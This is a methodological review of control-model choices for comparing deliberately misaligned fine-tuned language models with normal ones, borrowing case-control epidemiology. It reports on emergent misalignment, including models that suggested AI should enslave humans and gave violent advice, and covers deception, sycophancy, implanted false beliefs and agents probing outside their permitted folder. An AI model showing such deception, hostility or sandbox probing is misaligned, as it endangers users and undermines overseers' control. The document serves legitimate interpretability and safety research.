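# Designing sound comparisons between normal and deliberately deviant fine-tuned language models

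## Fine-tuned models, their internal differences, and case-control studies

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that already works. Developers fine-tune language models to make them answer questions clearly, write better code or follow a company's rules. Safety researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour under controlled conditions. They then often compare what happens inside the altered model and a normal one, and attribute the difference to the bad behaviour. Such comparisons are common in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Their weakness is that fine-tuning changes many things at once. A model trained on bad medical advice has also been trained on a lot of medical text of a particular tone and length, and it may have become worse at arithmetic.

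The *starting model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study, usually one its developer has already trained to chat. (Many papers call it the base model, but elsewhere that term means a model with no chat training.) A *deviant model* is a copy of the starting model that researchers have fine-tuned to show some unwanted or odd behaviour. A *control fine-tune* is a copy trained in the same way on data without the deviant content. The *contrast* consists of the models, inputs and measurements used in a comparison.

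### Ways of fine-tuning a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The simplest way to fine-tune it is on demonstrations, which is called supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes SFT as the same next-token prediction used in the model's original training, on different data. The model receives a prompt with an example answer, and training raises the probability of each token in the answer. The model is not trained to predict the prompt's tokens, so it learns to produce answers rather than imitate users. Because training covers every token of the answer, it cannot separate what an example is meant to teach from the example's incidental features. A model trained on thousands of samples of insecure code learns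 to write insecure code, but it also learns the layout, length and programming language of those samples.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a version of it, DPO for short, that needs no separate model to score the answers. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, training minimises

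−log σ( β · [ log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B)) ] )

π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, and π_ref(A) is the probability from a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was before this training. The constant β controls how closely the model must stay to that reference, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Each update makes A more likely and B less likely, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. To make a deviant model, researchers mark the bad answer as the better one. The two halves of the update push in opposite directions on anything A and B have in common, such as subject or length. This may partly explain why Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that DPO left their models closer to the starting model than training on demonstrations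 did.

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on documents rather than conversations. Researchers have a language model write many documents that take a chosen claim for granted, then train the target model on them as if they were more pretraining data. The documents can be newspaper articles, recipes or research papers (*what happens when you train models on false facts*). *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used the method to implant claims such as that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. When asked for estimates that depend on the claim without mentioning it, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, the fine-tuned models tended to reason from the implanted claim.

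Any of these methods can update all of a model's weights, but many studies use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which is far cheaper. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them. Where a layer would normally multiply its input x by a weight matrix W₀, the adapted layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

The matrices A and B are thin, so their product can change the layer's output along only a few directions. In GPT-3, whose layers work with 12,288 numbers per token, Hu and colleagues found that one or two such directions could be enough to learn a task. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the starting model, and leaving the adapter out later recovers the starting model. This is convenient for comparisons. The two models can still differ internally along many directions, because every later layer computes on the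 altered output of the earlier ones.

### Activations and the activation difference

While a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the weights, activations change with the text, and they encode what the model has computed about it so far. Single numbers rarely mean anything on their own, so researchers treat the list as a vector and look for directions that correlate with a subject, a tone or an intention.

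An *activation difference* is the activation in one model minus the activation in the other, at the same layer and the same token of the same text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) writes it as

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

The subtraction makes sense because the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the original. Two models trained separately can't be expected to use the same direction for the same thing, so the result would be nearly meaningless. Earlier research cited in the paper found that fine-tuned models' weights stay very close to those of the originals, so most directions should still represent the same things in both. It is equally important that both models process the same text. If each processed its own answers, the difference would also reflect every difference in wording.

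In the paper's procedure, both models process 10,000 passages of general text. The researchers record middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each passage, subtract one model's activations from the other's, and average the differences across passages at each of the five positions. The passages are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a difference that survives the averaging must come from the models. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) also subtracts activations so that the result reflects what fine-tuning changed and not what the prompt contained. Subtraction cancels only the effect of the text, so the difference still includes everything the training altered, including unwanted changes.

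This line of work is called model diffing, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) defines as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations and algorithms.

### Tools for reading a difference

Researchers have a handful of tools for interpreting a vector of several thousand numbers. The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the model and applies the model's last step, which normally turns the final layer's output into next-token probabilities, to produce a ranked list of tokens. A Patchscope, from *Patchscopes* (2024), gives similar information using a prompt. In the variant used for activation differences, researchers insert the vector at the end of a short prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and record which token the model predicts next.

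Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations while it generates text, to see how the vector changes the output. A multiple that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large produces gibberish. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a single direction in activation space to separate one kind of input from another, such as true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary facts and then checked how the probes classified implanted facts.

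A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. A crosscoder builds a single dictionary for two models, which lets researchers look for features that only one of them uses. However, some features that seem exclusive to one model are artifacts of the crosscoder's training.

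An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to accept activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in plain language. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, using activations from the starting model only, and then tested them on fine-tuned models. In one test, the fine-tuned models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best competing tool that works on a model's internals. However, the oracle receives every vector rescaled to a standard length, so it gets the direction of an activation difference but not its size. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also warns that an oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case a correct answer reveals nothing that the text would not.

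### Model organisms and emergent misalignment

Biologists study heredity in *model organisms* such as fruit flies, which are easy to breed and alter. AI researchers have borrowed the term for models that they have deliberately given a known behaviour. They use these models to study how the behaviour arises and to test whether tools can find it.

The best-known study of how a behaviour arises concerns emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original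 model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others contained violent advice. The original model had no extra coding training of any kind, secure or insecure, so the study's control datasets are needed to tell whether the insecure code caused the difference.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models also became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in several domains other than code, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice. In the same work, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. But when Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, with ordinary chat data making up half of each training set, only one became broadly misaligned. The dataset's label therefore doesn't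 establish whether a model is deviant, or how widely, so both need to be measured after training.

Model organisms are useful for testing tools because their makers know what the tools should find. In an auditing game, one group fine-tunes a model to have some knowledge or behaviour that ordinary prompting does not reveal, and investigators try to uncover it. The organisers can mark the result right or wrong, which nobody can do for a model whose faults are unknown. The secret-word models above served this purpose.

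The two uses need different controls. To explain how emergent misalignment arises, a researcher wants a control fine-tune that matches the deviant model as closely as possible in the kind of coding tasks, format and amount of training, so that little differs except the insecurity of the code. To judge a tool, the researcher needs to know how often it reports a hidden behaviour in models that have none, and whether the deviant model resembles the models on which people would use the tool in practice. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each organism with its starting model to check that the planted behaviour appears reliably, general abilities survive, and the model's answers and activations look natural.

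The same flaw can be harmless in a study of causes but invalidate a test of tools. Suppose that the subject of the training data shows up in the deviant model's activations on every text, whatever the text is about. In a study of causes, a well-matched control fine-tune has the same trace, so subtraction should remove most of it. In a test of tools, a tool can score well by picking up the trace without detecting any misbehaviour.

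### Case-control studies

A case-control study, a standard design in medicine, starts with people who already have a disease, the cases, and finds similar people without it, the controls. The researcher then looks back at what each group was exposed to. StatPearls' *Case Control Studies* (2023), a medical reference article, gives the example of Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer. If HIV infection is more common among the patients than among the controls, HIV may be a risk factor for the cancer.

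The usual summary is the odds ratio. In an invented example, 50 of 100 cases and 10 of 100 controls have HIV. The odds of infection are 50 to 50 among the cases and 10 to 90 among the controls, so the odds ratio is 9. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

That 9 is reliable only if the controls are well chosen. StatPearls gives the example of a study that draws its cases from all over the country and its controls from one small northern community where people rarely go outside. Such a study could easily find more sunburn among the cases, whether or not sunburn affects the disease. Confounding can also mislead researchers. It occurs when a factor they have not accounted for is related to both the exposure and the disease and makes them look connected.

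When comparing language models, the deviant model is the case and the normal model is the control. The parallel with epidemiology is loose. An epidemiologist studies people whose exposures are already set and works backwards from a disease to its possible causes, whereas a researcher who fine-tunes models chooses the exposure and can build a suitable control. The activations under study also result from the training, while a patient's exposures came before the illness. The problem with the northern community still has a close counterpart here. If one model has trained on 6,000 coding tasks and the other on none, a search for internal differences is likely to find ones related to code, and the researcher has to work out which differences relate to the deviance.

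## What the comparison is meant to estimate

A researcher who compares a deviant model with a normal one may want to know what a particular training run changed, what the deviant content of the training data changed, or how deviant models differ from normal ones in general. Each question requires a different baseline, so a comparison that answers one well may be useless for the others, even though the same activations can look like evidence on all three.

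Epidemiologists often define a causal effect as the difference in outcomes between two copies of a population that are identical except for the exposure. Mésidor, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Use of causal inference methods in case–control studies*, call these copies hypothetical, since nobody can give a group of people a drug and also withhold it from them. Researchers can make such copies of a language model, and they have to decide which ones to make.

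### Three questions about one deviant model

If the question is what a training run changed, the fine-tuned model should be compared with the starting model, which is exactly what would exist without the run. The answer includes every change, even changes in tone or arithmetic skill. This is the right question for someone deciding whether to release the fine-tuned model.

What the comparison estimates depends on which model serves as the baseline. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* mostly compares each fine-tuned model with the chat model it was trained from, but it also uses the version from before chat training as a baseline. The second comparison includes the effects of all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. An AI agent given this difference still identified the subject of the narrow fine-tuning about as well as it did with the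 first, although the trace was weaker.

The effect of the deviant content is the difference between the deviant model and a control fine-tuned in the same way on acceptable content. For a model trained on insecure code, the control could be a copy trained on secure solutions to the same coding tasks.

A question about deviant models in general has no single counterfactual, because a model can be normal for different reasons. It may have trained on corrected data, seen less of the bad data, or never been fine-tuned, and these normal models may differ internally. Even a well-matched pair of models can't answer such a question, because any feature of the deviant model may come from its particular dataset. The researcher needs many deviant models with different histories, and normal models with equally varied histories.

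### Splitting the activation difference

The difference between a deviant model and its starting model can be written as a sum:

h(deviant) − h(start) = F + D + C

F is the general effect of fine-tuning, which any run of that length and strength would have. D is the effect of the data's domain and format, such as Python code in short samples. C is the effect of the deviant content. A well-made control fine-tune has the first two effects and lacks the third:

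h(control) − h(start) = F + D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the content effect:

[h(deviant) − h(start)] − [h(control) − h(start)] = h(deviant) − h(control) = C

The starting model is worth measuring even though it cancels out of the comparison, because the measurement shows which of the other two models changed.

In an invented example, a researcher has a direction in activation space that seems to represent harmful intent, and measures how far each model's activations lie along it. The starting model scores 0.10, the control fine-tune 0.45 and the deviant model 0.70. The naive difference between the deviant and starting models is 0.60. But the control's score rose by 0.35 without any deviant content, so only the remaining 0.25 is attributed to that content. If the starting model had scored 0.70 instead, the deviant model would still be 0.25 above the control, but its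 score would not have changed during training. Harmless training would have lowered the score, and the deviant content would have prevented that drop.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made this double comparison for behaviour. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets they also trained controls on the same prompts with acceptable answers. They expressed each shift from the starting model as a fraction of the room left for the behaviour to increase:

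Δ = (r_after − r_start) / (1 − r_start)

Here r is the share of scored answers that show the behaviour. The average shifts for four of the eight measured behaviours were as follows.

| Behaviour | Deviant models | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.127 |
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |

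For three of these behaviours the controls hardly changed, so comparing the deviant models with the starting model alone would have given nearly the same result. For deception, about a fifth of the gap between the deviant models and the controls comes from the controls becoming less deceptive than the models they started from. Someone who compared only those two groups might report that bad data had raised deception by 0.543, when the rise from the starting level was 0.429.

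With this scaling the starting model does not cancel completely. The difference between the two shifts works out as

(r_deviant − r_control) / (1 − r_start)

The starting models' deception rates ranged from about 0.40 to 0.70. An increase of ten percentage points is therefore about a sixth of the largest possible increase for the least deceptive starting model, and about a third for the most deceptive. Some of each gap may also be due to chance, because there was only one run per model and dataset, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the two models in a pair shared a random seed.

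Another kind of double subtraction uses control inputs and no control fine-tune. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) studied what chat and safety training had changed in three models by comparing them with versions that had no chat training. If the trained model runs with its chat template, the markers that separate one turn from the next, and the earlier version runs on plain text, the difference between them mixes the effect of training with the effect of the markers. When both versions received the template, the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the difference fell by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

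Nakamura then took the difference on harmful requests and subtracted the average difference on harmless questions:

[h(after, harmful) − h(before, harmful)] − [h(after, harmless) − h(before, harmless)]

The main direction of the result was much closer to the "refusal direction", which earlier research had linked to a model's refusals. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, rose from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86. Some of this agreement follows from the definitions, because the refusal direction is the trained model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, and those are two of the four terms above.

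None of the four terms cancels, so the estimate still depends on the model before training. The subtraction removes any change that training made equally on every input. This helps find what is specific to harmful requests, but it could hide the deviance in a model whose character has changed on all texts. The subtraction also can't separate the effect of bad content from the effects of the training data's subject and format. Separating them still requires a control fine-tune.

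### When the effects do not add up

The sum F + D + C assumes that each effect is the same whatever the others are. If the bad content has a different effect in code than in medical advice, the subtraction gives

h(deviant) − h(control) = C + I

where I is the interaction between the content and everything else in the run. The result is still a correct answer about replacing bad content with good in this particular dataset. It is no longer a property of the bad content that the researcher can expect to find elsewhere.

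Interactions can be very large. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting examples contained no German words. The same model, without the instruction, continued lists for other users. Copies fine-tuned on 30,000 examples of either kind alone never answered ordinary questions in German, so adding the two separate effects would predict no German answers from a mixture. But when 30% of the 30,000 examples came from the model with the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 58.7% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. With a larger mixture of 5,000 of Michael's lists and 100,000 from other users, it did so 72% of the time.

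Clarke and colleagues suggest that when all the lists are Michael's, training mostly ties the trait to the task of continuing lists, because nothing in the data shows whether it belongs to Michael or to the task. The trait therefore doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. On their account, the other users' lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves Michael's name as the predictor. The experiment measured only behaviour, but behaviour depends on activations, so there is little reason to expect activations to add up either.

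Some deviant models are trained on a mixture of data, such as those that Karvonen and colleagues trained partly on ordinary chat data. The training data for the control should then include the same chat data in the same proportion. The content effect found with the mixture may not hold for the undiluted dataset.

The scale of measurement can also make the sum inaccurate. If harmless training already raises some probability from 0.50 to 0.95, bad content can add at most 0.05, even if it would have added 0.40 by itself. One check is to train four models, one on good advice and one on bad advice in each of two domains, such as medicine and finance. If the bad advice has about the same effect in both, the sum is a reasonable approximation for those domains. If it doesn't, the researcher should report a separate effect for each.

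### Confounders and bundled differences

Researchers often call style, subject and format "confounds" in a comparison of models. In epidemiology the word has a narrower meaning, which is easiest to see in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Down's syndrome is more common in later-born children, but being born later does not cause it. The mother's age influences both:

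birth order ← mother's age → Down's syndrome

The mother's age is a *confounder*, a common cause of the two things under study. It makes them associated even though neither causes the other. Comparing first-born and later-born children whose mothers were the same age removes the association.

A researcher who fine-tunes two copies of one model is running an experiment. The copies are identical beforehand, so nothing about them can have influenced which one received the insecure code. A later difference between them must come from something in the training or from chance. The difficulty is that the researcher assigned a whole dataset, and a dataset has many features:

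dataset → insecure code → activations
dataset → length and layout of the samples → activations

Length and layout are *bundled differences*: they change along with the deviant content, so the comparison can't separate their effects from the content's. Similarly, if a pill contains two active ingredients, even a perfect drug trial would show only the effect of the whole pill. Finding out which ingredient is responsible would require testing a different pill.

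If the exposure of interest is only the insecurity of the code, the choice of dataset is a confounder, because it determines the insecurity and also influences the activations through the layout. Epidemiologists studying birth order can adjust for age by comparing mothers of the same age, because some women have their first child at 40 and others their third. But if all the insecure samples are short and all the secure ones long, no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of insecurity and length, so the researcher has to write new training data.

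Nakamura's chat template is a bundled difference too, although the paper calls it a confound. Nothing caused both the safety training and the markers. The researcher applied the markers to one model and not the other, and could fix the problem by running the models again.

Pooling models from several experiments introduces true confounders. For example, one laboratory might make most of the deviant models in a collection and also use a high learning rate, which makes each training step larger. The laboratory then influences both whether a model is deviant and how far its activations moved, so the two will be associated even if the bad data had no effect on the activations.

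### Studying models that other people trained

The case-control design applies literally when researchers collect finished models and sort them by behaviour. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) assembled a collection suited to this design, although their purpose was to train models to report how their own safety had changed. They downloaded 121 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They scored each model's answers to 1,523 safety-related prompts on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request) and recorded the change from the starting model.

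A case-control study of these models would use the ones that became riskier as cases and others as controls, then look back at how their makers trained them. Because the makers chose the training, their purposes can be confounders. The exposure should be something in the training history rather than the activations, which are a result of the training.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as a case. Yoshida and colleagues classed a model as riskier if its average score rose by at least 0.08, and as substantially riskier if it rose by at least 0.60. They scored 13 categories of request separately, so the same model could be a case for cyberattacks and a control for copyright infringement.

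The *study base* is the population, over a stated period, that produced the cases. Controls should show how common the exposure was in that population. A useful test of a control is whether it would have entered the study as a case if it had behaved badly. The controls in the sunburn study could pass this test and still give a misleading estimate, because they came from only one part of the study base.

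The Hugging Face collection would need work before it could serve as a study base. The paper names every model but gives no sampling rule. Seventeen of the Qwen models are checkpoints that one owner saved from a few related training runs. If one of those runs made its model riskier, each of its checkpoints could be counted as a separate case. Other models in the collection are deliberate model organisms, including one that seems from its name to have been trained on the false cake-baking claim. Yoshida and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by never putting one owner's models in both the training and test sets.

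An invented example shows why the choice of controls matters. Suppose people upload 10,000 fine-tuned models in a year, 2,000 of them trained on unscreened data. A researcher finds all 200 deviant models and examines one in ten of the rest.

| Training data | Deviant | Not deviant | Controls examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscreened | 100 | 1,900 | 190 |
| Screened | 100 | 7,900 | 790 |

In the full population, the odds ratio is (100 × 7,900) / (100 × 1,900), or about 4.2. It is the same with the controls, (100 × 790) / (100 × 190), because taking one in ten shrinks both groups of controls equally and the fraction cancels. Mésidor and colleagues explain that this is why a case-control study inside a defined cohort can estimate the odds ratio that a study of the whole cohort would give. If the researcher had instead taken 980 controls from companies that screen nearly all their data, perhaps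 only 49 would have had unscreened data, and the odds ratio would have been 19.

The sampling distorts other quantities, such as the share of models with unscreened data that are deviant. That share is 34% in the study (100 of 290) but 5% in the population. Mésidor and colleagues describe a correction that weights each case by the share of cases in the population, and each control by the share of non-cases divided by the number of controls per case. Here the weights are 0.02 for cases and 0.98 / 4.9, or 0.2, for controls. The 100 cases with unscreened data then count as 2 and the 190 controls as 38, which gives 2 in 40, the correct 5%. The correction requires knowing how common deviant models are in the population, and for public fine-tunes that would itself take a survey.

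### Why not simply retrain the models?

Epidemiologists rely on observation largely because they can't make people smoke. Language model researchers can train a model on almost anything, as often as their budget allows. On this view, they should borrow from experimental design rather than epidemiology.

For questions about a particular run or its content, the objection is mostly right. A new control fine-tune is better than any adjustment of old data. But retraining doesn't remove a bundled difference unless the new dataset separates the bundled features. Experiments can also suffer from poor selection and measurement, which epidemiologists have studied closely.

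The objection is weaker for deviant models in general. Outsiders usually can't repeat the training of a released model, because they lack the data or the money. Assigning a behaviour may also change it. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) argues this about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. It points out that an agent told to be curious shows obedience, not necessarily curiosity.

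They therefore propose following agents as epidemiologists follow people in a cohort study, recording exposures as they occur and then waiting for outcomes. They gave 200 agents, built on nine models, the same 18 data-analysis tasks. The exposure was curiosity, which they defined as opening a file in the task folder that the agent knew it did not need. The outcome was probing, such as looking outside the folder or trying something the system blocked. Agents that had been curious earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of probing of agents that had not (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the underlying model, the task and how many commands the agent had already run.

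The result is suggestive, but Jiang and Colditz acknowledge that it could reflect unmeasured confounding. For instance, an early mistake might lead an agent both to open extra files and to look outside the folder. The study also provides little evidence about training, because agents built on the same model share its weights.

A researcher could combine observation and experiment by leaving the unneeded files out of the folder for a randomly chosen half of the agents, without telling any agent to be curious. If that half probed less than the rest, the files would be a cause of probing, and the behaviour would still have arisen without an instruction.

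## Choosing and matching the comparison model

Subtracting a control fine-tune from a deviant model removes what the two share, so the meaning of the remaining difference depends on the control. For a model trained on insecure code, researchers have four main controls to choose from.

| Comparison model | What it shares with the deviant model | What the difference still contains |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | The weights before training | Everything the training run changed |
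| A fine-tune on unrelated harmless data, such as maths problems | The starting weights and the general effect of fine-tuning | The subject, format and deviant content of the data |
| A fine-tune on the same coding tasks with secure solutions | The starting weights, the general effect and the prompts | Every difference between the good and bad answers, including length and style |
| A fine-tune on the same insecure code, with requests that make it innocent | The starting weights, the general effect and the answers | The requests, and what they imply about whoever wrote the code |

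The best of these options depends on the question. The control trained on innocent requests for insecure code is a poor choice for finding where a model represents security holes, because it has also learned to write insecure code, and subtracting it would remove that representation. But it is ideal for testing whether the apparent reason for writing the code matters.

The starting model takes the least work to use as a comparison, but it is also the easiest to misread. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters moved during fine-tuning along seven directions, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find each direction, they took the starting model's average activation under instructions that encouraged the trait and subtracted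 its average under instructions that discouraged it. They then ran 115 neutral prompts through each saved copy of a model and recorded how far its average activation had moved. In LLaMA and Gemma, training on bad medical advice and training on school maths problems moved the activations in almost the same direction, though the bad advice moved them further. Someone who compared only the medical model with its starting model might therefore have thought that direction was specific to the bad advice.

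A control trained on unrelated data reveals this kind of mistake, but the models being compared still differ in the subject of their training data. This can happen when researchers borrow a control from a neighbouring dataset. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and used good medical advice as the only harmless comparison. This is a proper match for the bad medical advice. For the finance and sports models, it controls only for the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, so a difference could come from finance or sport rather than from the recklessness.

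### The insecure-code controls

Betley and colleagues built two control datasets for the study that first reported emergent misalignment. One pairs coding tasks with secure solutions. The other, called educational-insecure, keeps the insecure answers but has the user request vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 seven times on each dataset and asked the resulting models eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. Both groups gave almost no misaligned answers. The educational models had trained on the same insecure code as the deviant ones, so the code alone can't explain the deviant models' broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues argue that writing insecure code is compatible with good intentions when the user asks for teaching material, but suggests bad intentions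 when the security holes are unexplained.

The educational models did misbehave on some inputs, though. When Dubiński and colleagues added a sentence about preparing class materials and a note about legitimate purposes to the same questions, the educational GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the secure models stayed near zero. GPT-4o models trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%, so the effect is not general. Measuring activation differences on neutral text would therefore compare the deviant GPT-4.1 with a model that behaves normally, but measuring them on lesson-like text would compare it with a mildly deviant one.

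Dubiński and colleagues describe the secure dataset as secure answers to the same user prompts as the insecure dataset, but Domingues and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of its prompts also appear in the insecure dataset. If Domingues and colleagues are right, the two groups of models were trained on mostly different coding tasks, and the difference between them includes the effect of those tasks. Both datasets are public, so researchers can check the overlap before relying on either description.

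Costa and Vicente measured how much fine-tuning on the secure code alone changes a model. They fine-tuned four large models on each dataset and had GPT-4o score the alignment of their answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Starting model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

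For the two GPT models, the starting model would have been almost as good a comparison as the control. For Qwen3, about a third of the drop in alignment also occurred in the control. That control's coherence score fell from 98.8 to 45.6, below the insecure model's 51.2, so some of its low alignment score may reflect muddled answers. The Qwen models were also trained with LoRA, rather than by updating all the weights as with the GPT models, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the training method caused the damage.

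The control mattered more in a subtler test. Costa and Vicente had the models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times in the role of each of 100 different people. They measured robustness as 1 divided by the average spread of the repeated answers. Robustness fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so the secure-code control showed four-fifths of the fall. That fraction depends on the scale. A 75% fall in robustness corresponds to about four times the original spread, and a 60% fall to about two and a half times, so the control accounts for only half of the added spread.

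The share of the change that appears in the control also depends on the questions, so a control that seems unnecessary for one measurement may be essential for another. On the moral questionnaire, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, so more than half of the rise also appeared in the control. On a personality questionnaire, the figures were 30%, 27% and 60%, so none of the rise appeared in the control.

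They also made the three-way comparison on activations, in Qwen3-235B. Each version of the model read 1,000 short role descriptions, and they calculated how many directions the resulting activations spread over. Their measure is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions and is zero elsewhere, PR equals k. In the last layer, the insecure model's ratio was 10.5% below the starting model's. The excess over the control's change was about 7 percentage points, so a third of the fall was common to both fine-tunes. Averaged over all 94 layers, the excess was only about half a point. Each version came from a single training run, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

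In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) count a model as emergently misaligned only if a copy fine-tuned on insecure code scores significantly worse than a control copy fine-tuned on secure code. Their test consists of 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would end the friendship, while the insecure copy described tracking the person down with a gun. They trained each of 12 open models with two random seeds, and only two models showed a significant gap with both seeds. On a ten-point scale, the gaps were 3.06 and 4.42 for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.02 and 1.21 for Qwen3-235B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the secure copy was on average about a point more misaligned than the insecure copy.

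With this definition, researchers avoid blaming insecure code for damage that any coding fine-tune would do. But a gap near zero could also mean that both copies were equally damaged, so researchers still need the starting model's score. Schreiber and Goldstein also compared the copies after equal amounts of training. In one DeepSeek run, the gap stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 steps and then widened sharply, so comparing copies at different steps could have confused the effect of training length with the effect of training content.

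### Same prompts, different answers

Domingues and colleagues used EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, to test prompt-matched controls across many subjects. They ran it on their eight models and thirteen datasets. For each fine-tuned model, they left out the items on the subject of its training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice wasn't penalised for giving bad medical advice.

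Averaged over all behaviours, the scaled shift from the starting model was 0.233 for the deviant models and −0.023 for the controls. The controls hardly moved on dangerous content (−0.016, against 0.175 for the deviant models), hostility to humans (0.002 against 0.232) or abusive language (−0.001 against 0.213). On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, even the deviant models shifted by only 0.042. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts therefore seems to have done little harm. The test includes provocative questions, but the controls faced the same ones, so provocation alone can't account for the deviant models' scores.

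The secure-code control for Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275, more than the average deviant model, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code is the only control in the study without matched prompts, and Domingues and colleagues accept that part of the insecure-code model's shift in Ministral may come from training on code in general. This is some support for matching prompts, although the secure-code controls for the other seven models did not show a similarly large shift.

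Domingues and colleagues report 104 controls. Since 104 is 8 × 13, this count must include the eight secure-code controls. Only the other 96 (8 × 12) have matched prompts. The outlier has little effect on the average, which would be −0.026 for the remaining 103 controls.

Ministral's deviant fine-tunes shifted by 0.565 on average, but Qwen3.8-27B's shifted by only 0.001, possibly because the LoRA additions left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Comparing the activations of a Qwen3.8 "deviant" model with those of its control would still reveal any traces of the different training texts, but these traces would have nothing to do with misbehaviour, because neither model misbehaves.

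Nghiem and colleagues ran a smaller matched experiment that measured both behaviour and activations. They took a dataset of first-person stories that endorse recklessness in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They fine-tuned each of four models on 1,000 reckless stories and, separately, on the 1,000 matching safe ones, with three seeds for each, for a total of 24 runs. Depending on the model, 7.4% to 26.4% of scored responses were misaligned after training on the reckless stories, compared with 0 to 0.46% after training on the safe ones.

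The activations separated less cleanly. Training on the safe stories moved LLaMA's activations 72% as far along the seven trait directions as training on the reckless ones did. The figure was 65% in Qwen and about a third in Mistral and Gemma. So most of the distance between LLaMA's deviant and starting models along these directions is not evidence of misalignment.

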